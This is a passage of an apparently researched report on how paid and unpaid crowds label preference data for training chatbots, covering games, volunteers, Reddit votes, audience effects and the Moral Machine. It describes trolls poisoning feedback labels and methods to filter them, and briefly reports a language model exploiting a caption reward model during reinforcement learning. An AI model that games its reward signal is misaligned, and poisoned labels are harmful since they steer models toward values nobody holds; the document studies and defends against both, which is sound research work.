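Zhou tested Armchair Commander's players on control pairs but had no paid group to compare them with. The closest comparison comes from Rapidata, the company that puts short tasks inside phone apps. According to *Rapidata vs. Prolific* (Teikari, 2026), Rapidata's users answer questions instead of watching advertisements and get no money. Teikari, who works for Rapidata, gave these users and paid participants on Prolific the same 300 questions. Each question showed a line of text and two images, and people had to pick the image that matched the text, for instance by counting ducks.

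The paid participants on Prolific got 98.0% of their answers right and the app users 91.6%. The gap disappears when several people answer each question. The majority was right on all 300 questions once seven paid participants or 23 app users had answered each one. Rapidata sells the app users' answers, so it had a motive to stress that the gap disappears, but not to exaggerate the gap itself.

Prolific is paid work at its best. It checks workers' identities and tracks how often researchers approve their work, and workers in this test earned about £25.67 an hour. Other paid crowds can do much worse. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compared how well people and language models work out whether "they" means one person or several, had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. Because all 41 were still paid, the cost per 100 usable examples rose from $41 to $93.

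Paid workers can now also hand the task to a chatbot, which wasn't an option when Krause and Kizilcec or Mao and colleagues ran their experiments. A chatbot can answer many control questions correctly, so a worwho relies on one could look exceptionally careful while submitting the chatbot's preferences as their own. Someone who judges responses out of curiosity has little reason to do this, because the chatbot would do the part that interests them. Teikari reports no check for chatbot use.

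### Questions without a right answer

All of these tasks had answers that could be wrong. In *Evaluating the impact of digital filters on the aesthetic appeal of photographs* (Povoa, 2014), people instead rated how attractive pictures were. Povoa built a playful Facebook app that showed four versions of a photograph, the original and three with Instagram filters, and people dragged each one to a rating of one to five stars. Some participants were volunteers, including people from Povoa's own network. Others came from Microworkers, a site for small paid jobs, and earned 30 cents for every 20 images. Redi and Povoa also addressed the choice between paid and volunteer crowds in a conference paper, *Crowdsourcing for rating image aesthetic appeal* (2014).

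Only 32% of the 414 volunteers who opened the app finished a first set of images, compared with 67% of the 258 paid workers. Of those who finished, Povoa removed 27.8% of the volunteers and 34.3% of the paid workers because they seemed unreliable, and concluded that volunteers who finished had taken the task more seriously.

That conclusion is uncertain, because a gap of this size could easily be chance with 133 volunteers and 172 workers left at that stage. The gap also comes entirely from one of four checks, which removed anyone who gave more than one wrong answer about what a photograph had shown. Workers had more chances to fail this check, because the questions came once every 20 images and the average worker rated about twice as many images as the average volunteer. The other three checks removed 20% of the volunteers and 18% of the workers.

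None of the checks could establish whether a rating was correct because, as Povoa acknowledges, matters of taste have no right answer. A year earlier, *Crowdsourcing-based Multimedia Subjective Evaluations* (Redi, Hoßfeld and colleagues, 2013) had compared online crowds with people in a laboratory. According to Povoa, who was one of the researchers, the groups largely agreed on how recognisable the subject of a photograph was but much less on how attractive the photograph was, which is a matter of taste. Povoa attributed the weaker agreement to the layout, which put the two rating scales side by side. But the Facebook app did not use that layout, and its ratings still correlated only weakly with the laboratory's (0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement) after Povoa had removed the unreliable participants.

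Without an answer key, researchers often rely on agreement between annotators. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI assistance with subjective labelling, took its test questions from examples on which earlier annotators had strongly agreed. This is a sensible way to catch people who aren't reading, but it leaves out the examples that divide attentive people, where a difference in values would show up.

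In his dissertation research at Munich, Jacob Beck found that annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. It's hard to say whether their earlier or later labels were more accurate. If the same drift occurs in preference data, HH-RLHF's paid annotators could end up labelling differently from Arena's visitors, who make far fewer comparisons each, even if both groups started with the same views.

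If people in two crowds with the same preferences clicked the wrong response at random, at the error rates in Teikari's test (2.0% for one crowd and 8.4% for the other), their results would differ by at most 6.4 percentage points. For example, if 73% of each crowd preferred a cautious refusal, it would get 72.1% of the first crowd's choices and 69.1% of the second's. A larger gap would need another cause, such as different prompts, different tastes, or a consistent habit like the CrowdFlower workers' tendency to say no. People probably make more mistakes when comparing two long chatbot responses than when counting ducks, so the limit for preference data may be somewhat higher.

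## Does wanting to have fun change what people choose?

Players and volunteers don't make enough random mistakes to explain a large gap between their labels and those of paid workers. But wanting to have fun could produce such a gap even if nobody made a mistake. People who enjoy a task do more of it, so their tastes count for more in the data. Someone looking for amusement may prefer a surprising or rude response to a useful one. And some people choose responses they don't actually prefer, because they enjoy seeing what they can get a chatbot to do.

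### Why people take part

Many people who work without pay do it for reasons other than fun. On the website Galaxy Zoo, volunteers classify the shapes of galaxies in telescope images. Raddick, Bracey and colleagues (2013), in *Galaxy Zoo*, asked nearly 11,000 of them to pick their most important reason for taking part from a list of twelve. The largest share, 39.8%, chose contributing to scientific research, and only 2.8% chose fun. Another 8.9% chose the beauty of the images, but even if they are included, fewer than 12% took part mainly for enjoyment.

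The survey probably missed many casual visitors. Only about 6% of registered volunteers answered the main invitation, which went out in a newsletter, and someone who had classified five galaxies for fun and left was unlikely to be among them. The survey also asked for a single main reason, which hid any others. *Types of Motivation Affect Study Selection, Attention, and Dropouts in Online Experiments* (Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke, 2017) covers 7,674 volunteers on LabintheWild, where people take part in short experiments and get personal feedback instead of money. These volunteers rated each of five reasons separately on a five-point scale, and most had several motives at once. Fun averaged between 4.1 and 4.2, above helping science (3.6 to 3.8) and boredom (3.1).

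Earlier surveys of Mechanical Turk workers, summarised by Jun and colleagues, found that some worked for fun, to kill time, for the challenge or to practise their English, as well as for money. Comparing paid with unpaid labels is therefore only a rough way to compare motives, because some paid workers are enjoying themselves and many volunteers have a serious purpose.

Volunteers who want to help science seem the most likely to finish. On LabintheWild, volunteers were about 1.17 times as likely to complete an experiment for each extra point on the science scale, and this was the only motive that still predicted completion after Jun and colleagues adjusted for age and gender. At Galaxy Zoo, people who had come mainly for fun rated contributing to research lower than the average volunteer did (5.2 against 5.9 out of 7). So OpenAssistant's volunteers, who wanted to build an open chatbot, may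 label differently from people who only want to be entertained.

### Having fun and killing time

Jun and colleagues found that boredom and fun had opposite effects on volunteers' attention. Near the end of each experiment, volunteers answered four questions about how enjoyable it had been, one of which was worded in reverse. About 10% gave the same answer to all four, which suggests they weren't reading the questions. Each extra point of boredom raised the odds of giving identical answers by 20%, while each extra point of fun lowered them by 16%.

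Bored volunteers were also worse at following instructions. The consent form contained a sentence asking people to click on its last word, and only 7.6% of volunteers did so. Each additional point of boredom went with 44% higher odds of missing the instruction. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the volunteers their motives, but they fit the earlier finding that players who choose a game can be careful labellers. A phone user who labels pictures to skip an advertisement may resemble the bored volunteers more than the ones having fun.

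Boredom was also more common among younger volunteers, so a website that discards inattentive people's labels will tend to discard more of young people's labels and underrepresent their tastes. Jun and colleagues warn that routine data cleaning can make the remaining sample less representative.

Motives had little effect on the answers themselves. In one of the three experiments, people chose which two of three words belonged together, a test of whether they think holistically or analytically, and their motives made no difference to the result. In another, people rated the look of the same websites twice. Those who took part to compare themselves with others were slightly less consistent, while taking part for fun had no effect on consistency. The analysis did not examine whether motives changed which websites people liked, the question that matters most for preference data.

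Motives can still change a dataset by changing who contributes to it. LabintheWild advertised its third experiment, a colour vision test, with the question "Can we guess your age?" This advertisement attracted more people who wanted fun than the other two did. *Framing Effect*, by August, Oliveira and colleagues, likewise found that an online experiment's slogan can bias the sample of volunteers.

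The bias grows if the people who enjoy a task also stay longer. Suppose that 20 of a website's 100 visitors love jokes and give 50 labels each, while the other 80 lose interest after five. The joke-lovers would supply 1,000 of the 1,400 labels, or 71%. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to score jokes highly, even though being amused changed nobody's choices. Similarly, a few players dominated Armchair Commander's labels. A developer who pays for labels can prevent this imbalance by buying the same number from everyone.

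### Moral choices in video games

Although nobody gets hurt in a game, most of the evidence suggests that playing one doesn't loosen people's morals, at least when they are new to it.

In *Mirrored morality*, Weaver and Lewis (2012) had 75 people complete a moral values questionnaire and then play the first act of Fallout 3, a post-apocalyptic role-playing game. The researchers recorded the sessions and coded each moral decision. Most players behaved decently and treated the game's characters much as they would treat real people. Their questionnaire answers also predicted their decisions, which suggests that they still applied their own values while playing. Players who behaved badly felt guiltier but enjoyed the game no less.

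Figures from game developers also support this. According to *You're Just Gonna Be Nice* (2023), an article on how players approach moral choices, Peter Molyneux said 10% of Fable players played as evil characters. The makers of Mass Effect 3 reported that two-thirds of players took the kinder of its two paths. Some of the third who took the harsher path may just have wanted to see that version of the story, so choosing it is weak evidence that a player is harsh in life.

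There are still reasons to expect people to choose differently in games than in life. According to one theory, players set their moral concerns aside so they can keep enjoying a game. But the media researcher Daniel Shafer points out that the theory didn't cover games that let players choose between good and evil. In a shooting game, players have to shoot to continue, so shooting reveals less about them than it would in a game where they could spare the character.

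Popular Science's *GameSci* (2012), an article about Weaver's research, suggests that people who know a game well might start treating its moral choices as moves towards winning. Science in Public's *How good or evil are you when gaming?* describes some theorists' similar concern that "morality meters", which show players how good or evil they have been, encourage them to make moral decisions for instrumental reasons. Weaver and Lewis watched people play only the first act, so their results can't show how people choose after a hundred hours of play.

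The same could happen in a labelling game. A new player might choose the response they think is better, while a regular player might choose the kind that has earned the most currency so far. The scoring would cause this difference, and bonuses in a paid job could cause it just as easily.

None of this evidence compares the same people's choices inside and outside a game, and deciding whether to rob a fictional shopkeeper is very different from judging two chatbot responses. Still, the evidence suggests that people don't stop caring about right and wrong when they play. A more plausible worry is that they also care about something else, such as whether a response makes them laugh.

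### What people pick when they want a laugh

Cards Against Humanity is a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card they hold. Many of the cards are deliberately offensive. *Cards Against AI* (Ofer and Shahaf, 2022) analysed about 300,000 rounds from the game's website, where a player sees a prompt and ten possible punchlines and picks the funniest. The players were there for fun, and nobody had recruited them to label anything. But the records have the form of preference data, with ten responses to each prompt instead of the usual two.

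Short, crude cards did best. Players picked each of "Syphilis", "Incest" and "The death penalty" more than 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They picked "The significance of eyes in King Lear" less than 2% of the time. Cheerful cards, such as one about having a wonderful time at the zoo, also tended to lose.

Ofer and Shahaf then trained models to predict the winning card. Their main classifier was right in 20.4% of rounds, about twice as often as chance, and did equally well when it saw only the punchlines and not the prompt. Choosing the card with the best past record did slightly better, at 20.7%. The models had therefore learned which cards people like, but hardly anything about which card suits which prompt. Accuracy fell to 14.6% on punchlines missing from the training data, so only part of what the models had learned about people's taste applied to new jokes.

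A reward model that behaved this way would give crude responses higher scores whatever the question. But picking "Syphilis" as the funniest card doesn't mean a player wants a chatbot to joke about syphilis with a worried patient. The player knows it's a game, but the data doesn't record this unless somebody adds it. Ofer and Shahaf warn against using the data to train models for real-world tasks.

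Readers who rate captions for The New Yorker also do it for fun, but a model would learn something quite different from their ratings. Every week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in thousands of suggestions. Other readers then rate these online as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released 284 million of these ratings, covering 2.2 million captions from 365 contests.

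The magazine's editors remove offensive captions before the public sees any. The raters may enjoy crude jokes as much as Cards Against Humanity's players do, but they can't show it in their ratings, so only the Cards Against Humanity data could teach a model that obscene jokes win. *Humor in Collective Discourse* (Radev, Stent and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the caption contest, found that the funniest captions tended to be negative in tone and about people. Both crowds may therefore prefer gloomy jokes to cheerful ones.

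The website's effort to keep rating enjoyable also affects the data. Most captions aren't funny. On a scale where 1 means unfunny and 3 means funny, the average is 1.2, and even the ten best in each contest average only 1.8. An algorithm therefore shows people the more successful captions more often, which helps to find the winner and spares raters long runs of unfunny captions. The top 5% of captions get an average of 821 ratings each and the bottom half get about 85, so the scores for good jokes are much more precise than those for bad ones.

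Zhang and colleagues also asked paid workers on Prolific to judge some of the captions. When shown one from a contest's top ten and one ranked around 1,000th, the workers picked the higher-ranked caption only about 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The ranking averages the judgments of hundreds of volunteers, and a single volunteer might agree with it no more often than a single worker does. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that, so the result doesn't show that paid workers and volunteers have different senses of humour. A former cartoon editor of the magazine compared whole groups of ten captions and identified the higher-ranked group 94% of the time. Paid workers given the same groups did so about 58% of the time.

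A model could learn from the volunteers' ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of captions with clearly different ratings, then used it to choose the best of several captions written by Mistral-7B, a small language model. GPT-4, acting as judge, picked the untrained model's captions over human ones ranked around 1,000th in 11.5% of contests, and the reward model's selections in 21.4%. Using the same reward model for reinforcement learning brought no improvement. Zhang and colleagues suspect that changing a word or two can ruin a joke, so the language model soon began producing captions that the reward model couldn't rate accurately. Training the language model directly on the pairs raised its rate to 17.6%.

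That model was weak by today's standards. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a small amount of human data to get language models to rank captions as well as experts do, so the difficulty in 2024 doesn't mean that models can't learn what amuses people.

Recent chatbots, however, usually pick different cards from the players. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,947 newer rounds from the same website. The models picked the player's card in 13% to 18% of rounds, while always picking the most popular card would have matched the player in 19%. The models agreed with one another more often, in 21% to 45% of rounds.

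The models seem to avoid certain subjects, but not vulgarity. Cards about politics and society made up 6% to 8% of their picks and 14% of the players', and cards about identity made up 3% to 5% against 10%. But four of the five models chose bodily humour more often than people did (31% to 40% of picks, against 21%). GPT-5.2 came close to the players on bodily humour and was the only model that picked fewer sexual jokes than they did. Possible causes include the labels of professional annotators, safety training and the text that the models first learned from. Fettach and colleagues also found that the models favoured cards in certain positions on the list.

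The Cards Against Humanity data doesn't include paid workers choosing from the same ten cards, so it can't separate the effect of wanting a laugh from the effects of the game's instructions, its cards and the sort of person who plays it. Paid workers might well pick "Syphilis" too if asked which card was funniest.

### People who don't mean it

Some people enjoy a chatbot most when it misbehaves. In August 2022, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public and let users mark its messages as good or bad. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) reports that about 70% of the users who shared their data had ordinary conversations, while the other 30% sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot. Paid workers rated 75% of the first group's messages as high quality, compared with 45% of the second group's.

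A user who provokes a chatbot can still give honest feedback. They can type something vile and then accurately report that the chatbot handled it badly, which is why Xu and colleagues considered adversarial conversations useful for training. Trolling is harmful when the feedback itself is false, because it could push a model towards values that nobody holds, including the troll.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested how much damage trolls could do and whether software could find them. They started with messages that paid workers had labelled as safe or unsafe, then simulated trolls by changing some of the labels. Half of the simulated users were honest "helpers" and half were trolls, and each had about ten messages. Ju and colleagues trained a classifier on 200 messages at a time and tested it on clean data.

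They compared several ways of cleaning the labels. The simplest works on one label at a time. It splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and has the model predict the labels in the part left out. It then deletes any example where the prediction differs from the user's label. Another method first removes users whose labels differ from the model's predictions too often, then checks the remaining users' labels one at a time.

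The table shows the final classifier's error rate. "Hard" messages are ones that people wrote to fool a classifier, for instance by being hurtful without using rude words.

| Simulated trolls | No cleaning | Label by label | By user, then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Ordinary troll: reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Master troll: does the same with hard messages | 29% | 18% | 11% |
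| Lazy troll: labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Safe troll: marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Unsafe troll: marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Gaslight troll: sends only hard, unsafe messages and marks them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

With ordinary trolls, checking users as well as labels cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. Knowing exactly which labels were false would have cut it to 8%. Removing suspicious users without the second step gave 23%, which was worse than checking labels one by one. That method also discards the correct labels that ordinary trolls give to a fifth of their messages.

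A user's record helps because a single odd label is ambiguous. It could be a lie, a slip, or a case where the model is wrong. Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method that puts this into a formula:

score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the same user's other labels)

Trust in a label is the probability that the model gives it, and α sets how much that trust counts compared with the user's record. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives a label from each of two users a probability of 0.4. If the first user's other labels average 0.9 and the second's average 0.2, the two labels score 0.65 and 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program keeps the first label and deletes the second, even though the model gives both the same probability.

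Ju and colleagues also tried this softer method on real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Paid workers had judged whether each of 527 user messages was a good response. The method found the bad ones more accurately than checking one message at a time. But bad messages are easier to find than false labels, because many of them contain rude words.

No method worked against gaslight trolls. They never submit a safe message, so the data contains no correctly labelled examples of the hard, unsafe kind from which the model could learn that the trolls' labels are wrong. Cleaning the data by user even raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. Ju and colleagues consider such trolls a realistic threat.

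Trolls are harder to find in preference data than in these tests. Most people usually agree on whether a message is safe, so frequent disagreement with the majority is a reasonable sign of bad faith. But a filter on preference data, like Arena's test for suspicious voters, can't distinguish a troll from someone who honestly likes rude responses. Removing both will make people's preferences look more uniform than they are. The top row of the table shows a mild version of this problem. With no trolls, cleaning raised the error rate slightly because the program deleted some honest labels.

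Some of the sites where trolls are most likely also have short records for each user. The average Arena visitor votes too few times for this kind of check to reveal much. It would work much better in Armchair Commander, where each player gave far more answers.

Xu and colleagues at Meta used the public's feedback to improve a chatbot. People rated 94.4% of the responses from the retrained version, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for the original. But the researchers combined users' feedback with paid workers' judgements to decide which responses the new model should imitate and which it should avoid, so some of the values in the data came from paid annotators.

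## Does an audience change what people choose?

People may choose differently when they can see others' choices or others can see theirs. This complicates any comparison of paid and unpaid labels, because each source has a different audience. Reddit users vote on comments that already display a score. Players of the Moral Machine get a results page they can show to friends. In the ESP game, the audience is a partner whose word has to match, and in paid annotation it is the customer, who can reject the work. Arena's voters have hardly any audience, since they judge responses to their own prompts and don't see anyone else's vote.

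### Reddit votes as labels

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or SHP, contains 385,000 preference pairs from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. Each pair consists of a post that asks a question, for instance about cooking or the law, and two human-written comments that answer it. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes.

A comment posted early has more time to collect votes, so it can outscore a later one that people prefer. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Suppose a comment posted at 9 a.m. has 40 points and one posted at 11 a.m. has 60. The second scored higher despite having two fewer hours to collect votes, so SHP counts it as preferred. If the scores were reversed, SHP would leave the pair out, because the head start could explain the difference.

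Other developers have used simpler rules. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper from Anthropic, made 1.1 million training pairs from Reddit by treating the comment with more upvotes as better. *WorldPM* (2025) took pairs of responses from Reddit, StackExchange and Quora and labeled the one with more net upvotes as preferred. SHP is still in use, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) tested an alignment method on four of its subreddits.

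SHP's creators warn that its labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted independently. Voters can see a comment's score, and a high score attracts more upvotes. A reward model trained on SHP may therefore predict private choices badly.

### How one vote attracts others

The warning is based on a randomised experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), *Social influence bias*. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit to start with an upvote, start with a downvote, or be left alone as a control group. Because the assignment was random, any later difference in ratings between the groups couldn't be due to quality.

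According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than a comment left alone. Comments with artificial upvotes ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes, but other readers also corrected them with upvotes, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

An early upvote could raise a score by changing readers' opinions or by encouraging more generous readers to vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers could separate these possibilities because they observed the same users many times. They found little evidence that the artificial votes attracted different types of people. But groups of users gave a different proportion of upvotes after seeing a manipulated rating, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

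Upvotes led to herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories in the site's "fun" category. This doesn't show that people ignore other people's votes when they are enjoying themselves, because the category describes the story rather than the reader's motive, and plenty of people read about politics for entertainment.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit itself. Between September 2013 and January 2014, a program cast random votes on new posts and comments. The researchers checked the scores four days later and subtracted their own vote before comparing them.

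| Artificial vote | Change in a post's average final score | Change in a comment's average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +11.0% | No significant change |
| Downvote | −5.2% | −37.4% |

These averages depend heavily on a few very popular posts and comments, since most comments received no votes. Tests that compared the whole range of scores showed a difference for upvoted comments, even though the average barely changed.

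On Reddit, votes also affect what people see. Glenski and Weninger think the upvoted posts did better largely because Reddit showed them to more people. They suggest that a single downvote could push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit displays by default, so few readers could offset the downvote. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time, and its users could have friends there. Duncan Watts, a Microsoft researcher who commented on that study for MIT News, described friends "stepping in" to correct bad ratings, but Reddit users mostly don't have friends on the site to do this.

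SHP's rule about posting times removes the advantage of being early, but not the advantage of a lucky first vote. Unlucky comments may never get into the dataset, because SHP requires a score of at least 2. A comment starts at 1, so after one hasty downvote it needs two upvotes to qualify, and readers may no longer see it.

SHP's creators recommend using only pairs in which one comment scored at least twice as much as the other, since these reflect stronger preferences. This filter should also reduce the effect of herding. The average boost of 25% can reverse the order of two comments with similar scores, but it can't create a twofold gap by itself. Some comments will have gained much more than 25%, though, so the filter can't remove every label that depended on luck.

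People can herd without caring what others think of them. Reddit shows a vote total but not who voted which way, and its users are mostly strangers. Glenski and Weninger found that more than 99.9% of comments replied to someone the writer had never replied to before. Voters therefore have little reason for social display, or choosing based on how the choice will look to others. Commenters have more reason, because their usernames appear beside their scores. Social display on Reddit probably affects the responses in SHP more than the choices between them.

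### Moral answers in front of other people

Psychologists have studied how people present themselves to others by using dilemmas about harming one person to save several. In *The strategic moral self*, Rom and Conway (2018) found that people know refusing to do harm makes them seem warm but less competent, and that accepting it gives the opposite impression. They then tested whether people use this knowledge when choosing their answers.

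In one experiment, 200 Mechanical Turk workers imagined being interviewed for a scholarship they badly wanted. Half read that the foundation was looking for a good-natured, helpful person who was a good listener. The other half read that it wanted a skilled, ambitious person who was a good thinker. Everyone then considered the same dilemma and reported the answer they thought the interviewers expected, their private answer, and the answer they would give the interviewers. The averages below come from Rom (2017), *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, the dissertation that includes this research. Scores range from 1 (the harm is not appropriate) to 7 (the harm is appropriate).

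| | Foundation wants warmth | Foundation wants competence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the interviewers expect | 4.60 | 5.64 |
| Private answer | 5.28 | 5.16 |
| Answer given to the interviewers | 4.37 | 5.40 |

The foundation's wishes shifted public answers by about one point, or 0.45 standard deviations, but did not significantly change private ones. Most of the shift came from people who wanted to seem warm and so accepted harm less readily in their public answers than in their private ones. Another experiment, about a job interview for a military doctor, also produced a shift of 0.45 standard deviations. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* (Jin and Peng, 2021) reports a similar effect among Chinese students preparing for imagined job interviews.

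However, these interviewers didn't exist. The scholarship experiment also asked each person for a private and a public answer to the same dilemma, which may have suggested that the two should differ. The results show that people know how to adjust their answers, but not how often they do it for a real audience.

Andersson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial and moral behavior under decision reveal in a public environment*, used a real audience. They seated 374 Swedish students in small groups to answer questions on silent handheld clickers. In the public version, a screen then showed each student's name, photograph and choice, and the experimenter read the choices aloud. In the private version, nobody's choices appeared. Since students sat with other people in both versions, the comparison isolates the effect of revealing the answers. *Being watched*, a paper on how audiences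 affect behaviour, likewise distinguishes believing that someone is watching from merely having company.

Each student considered four dilemmas. On average, they accepted the harm in 2.03 of them in private (51%) and 1.75 in public (44%). The paper's text swaps the two averages, but its regression results and discussion make the direction clear. The change is modest, but it reverses the majority because opinion was so evenly divided. A reward model trained on the public answers would favour refusing to do harm, while one trained on the private answers would slightly favour accepting it.

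With an audience, students cooperated more but gave about the same amount to charity. In a game where they could contribute to a shared pot, 84% cooperated in public and 72% in private. Their charity donations were 28 kronor in public and 30 in private. Andersson and colleagues suggest that people dislike standing out as either mean or unusually generous.

It is unclear whether friends have more influence than strangers. Revealing answers had no clearly different effect on the moral choices of students who recognised others in the room, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. Recognising a classmate also isn't the same as choosing to send a friend your results, which people can avoid if they don't like how the results make them look.

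None of these experiments involved chatbots. If the same pattern holds for preference data, annotators whose names appear beside their choices might pick a considerate response over a crude joke they found funnier. Anonymous visitors to a website would have less reason to hide their taste. Researchers comparing the two groups could then mistake an effect of anonymity for an effect of fun.

### Games that reward agreement

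A partner who has to give the same answer constrains people's choices much more than other audiences do. Suppose a game shows two chatbot responses, one plain and one joking, and 70% of players prefer the plain one. Each player earns a point when a randomly chosen partner picks the same response.

If everyone else chooses honestly, a player who loves jokes can expect 30 points from 100 rounds by picking the joke, or 70 by picking the plain response. If half of the joke-lovers notice this and switch, the joke's share of the labels falls from 30% to 15%, which gives the remaining joke-lovers even more reason to switch. Eventually the data may contain no sign that anyone likes jokes.

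The reward model would learn the wrong strength of preference well before then. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a 70% to 30% split into a 0.85-point lead for the plain response, and an 85% to 15% split into a 1.73-point lead, although nobody's taste has changed. A chatbot trained on these scores would joke less than the players' real preferences justify.

Players can even agree on a response that most of them like less. Suppose 60% of them prefer the joke, but everyone assumes strangers will pick the plain response. They all pick the plain one and score, which seems to confirm their assumption. Players who have no idea what strangers like could agree on the longer response, or the one on the left.

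Andersson and colleagues also asked 195 other students to predict the most common answers to two of the dilemmas, with lottery tickets as prizes for correct guesses. One dilemma was whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. 82% of the students predicted that most people would divert it when answering privately, and 83% predicted the same for public answers. These guesses leave out how large the students expected the majority to be.

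The guesses were right about which answer would be more common. But a guess about the majority can't reveal a shift that leaves the same answer in the majority, such as a fall in support from 80% to 70%. Developers can still use such guesses to learn what people consider normal, though they need to ask a different question to learn how many people want something else.

### The requester as an audience

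Paid annotators can face a similar incentive without a partner. In Krause and Kizilcec's picture game, players tried to find the label other players had given most often. The same software scored the paid workers' labels and determined whether they could collect their pay. The workers didn't see other people's labels, but one who guessed how the software worked would have had a financial reason to give the obvious answer.

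Requesters can also influence answers by revealing what they are interested in. In another of the experiments in Rom's dissertation, 120 participants at a German university received €2 each to answer three moral dilemmas. Half read that the study was measuring logical reasoning, and the other half that it was measuring emotional competency. The first group rated the harm as more acceptable, by 4.74 to 4.06 on a seven-point scale. That is a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations. (The dissertation prints an effect size of 1.70, which doesn't fit its own averages.)

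A single sentence about the study's purpose was therefore enough to change people's answers. They may have wanted to look good to the researchers, but Rom acknowledges that the word "logical" could have made them think more about logic. The scholarship experiment counts against that explanation, since the foundation's wishes changed only the public answers. It is also somewhat reassuring about paid work, because the Mechanical Turk workers told the researchers who were actually paying them that their private view differed from the one they would give in the interview.

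There is only weak evidence that people change their moral answers when a researcher watches them. In *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, Lee, Sul and Kim (2018) told 24 Korean students that two experimenters would monitor and write down their answers, and promised another 24 that their answers would stay anonymous. The students who thought they were being watched were less willing to accept harm, especially when it meant directly injuring someone.

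Szumowska and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and did not find the expected pattern, according to FORRT's entry of the same title in an online atlas of replications. The reported statistics imply about 156 participants, more than three times as many as in the original. The effect of being watched barely differed between types of dilemma (partial eta squared was 0.002, meaning that the difference accounted for about 0.2% of the relevant variation). The entry gives only that test, so being watched could still have a small effect that is similar for every type of dilemma.

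Annotators can reasonably try to please the developer when they are meant to judge on the developer's behalf, but PRISM and Community Alignment asked for people's own opinions. If some of their annotators instead chose the responses they thought an AI developer would prefer, a reward model trained on those choices would learn the annotators' idea of a respectable chatbot, which may be more cautious than the one they would enjoy using.

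## What did the Moral Machine game show about moral preferences?

The Moral Machine is the largest attempt to collect moral preferences through play. The website opened in June 2016, and by December 2017 about 2.3 million visitors had made 39.61 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) calls it a "serious game". The players were unpaid, and each decision has the same form as a preference label. Researchers have since built decision models from these choices and used them to judge language models.

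### Thirteen crashes at a time

Players see a drawing of a car whose brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills one group of characters, and if it swerves, it kills another. Each group has one to five members, chosen from 20 types that include babies, executives, homeless people, dogs and cats. Players click the outcome they prefer. Awad and colleagues added some characters, such as criminals and doctors, mostly to make the game less repetitive.

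Each session has 13 dilemmas that vary nine features. Twelve of the dilemmas focus on the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species or number, with two for each feature, and the thirteenth is random. The software randomly varies the other three features: whether the car must swerve to save a group, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

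The game has no points and no way to win. At the end, players see which character they spared most, which they sacrificed most, and how much each dimension mattered to them compared with the average player. They can share these results with friends.

A results page could encourage players to choose answers that will look good on it. To check whether seeing the page changed later answers, Awad and colleagues analysed only each player's first completed session, before the page had appeared. The nine effects kept the same direction and order. Players who already knew about the page, perhaps from a friend's results, could still have chosen answers to look good.

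### What an effect of 0.49 means

The researchers estimated how much each dimension mattered by subtracting one probability from another. For age, the calculation is

effect of age = P(young characters spared) − P(elderly characters spared)

In the game, both young and elderly characters are sometimes passengers, sometimes jaywalkers and sometimes in the path of a car that would have to swerve to miss them. Because the software assigns these circumstances at random, they balance out over millions of dilemmas, and the remaining difference in how often players spare each group is due to age. Statisticians call this difference an average marginal component effect.

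The effect of age, meaning the difference between the probability of sparing young characters and that of sparing elderly ones, was 0.49. When a dilemma set the two groups against each other, sparing one meant killing the other, so players spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the elderly about 25.5%. If everyone had ignored age, the effect would have been zero.

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Players had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. The strong preference for humans suggests that most players took the question seriously, since anyone answering as a joke could easily have chosen to save the pets.

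The preferences varied by country. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, than in the Southern one, which includes most of Latin America. Southern players had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women over men. The more a country differed from the United States in an international survey of values, the more its players' choices tended to differ from those of American players (a correlation of 0.49).

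### Who played

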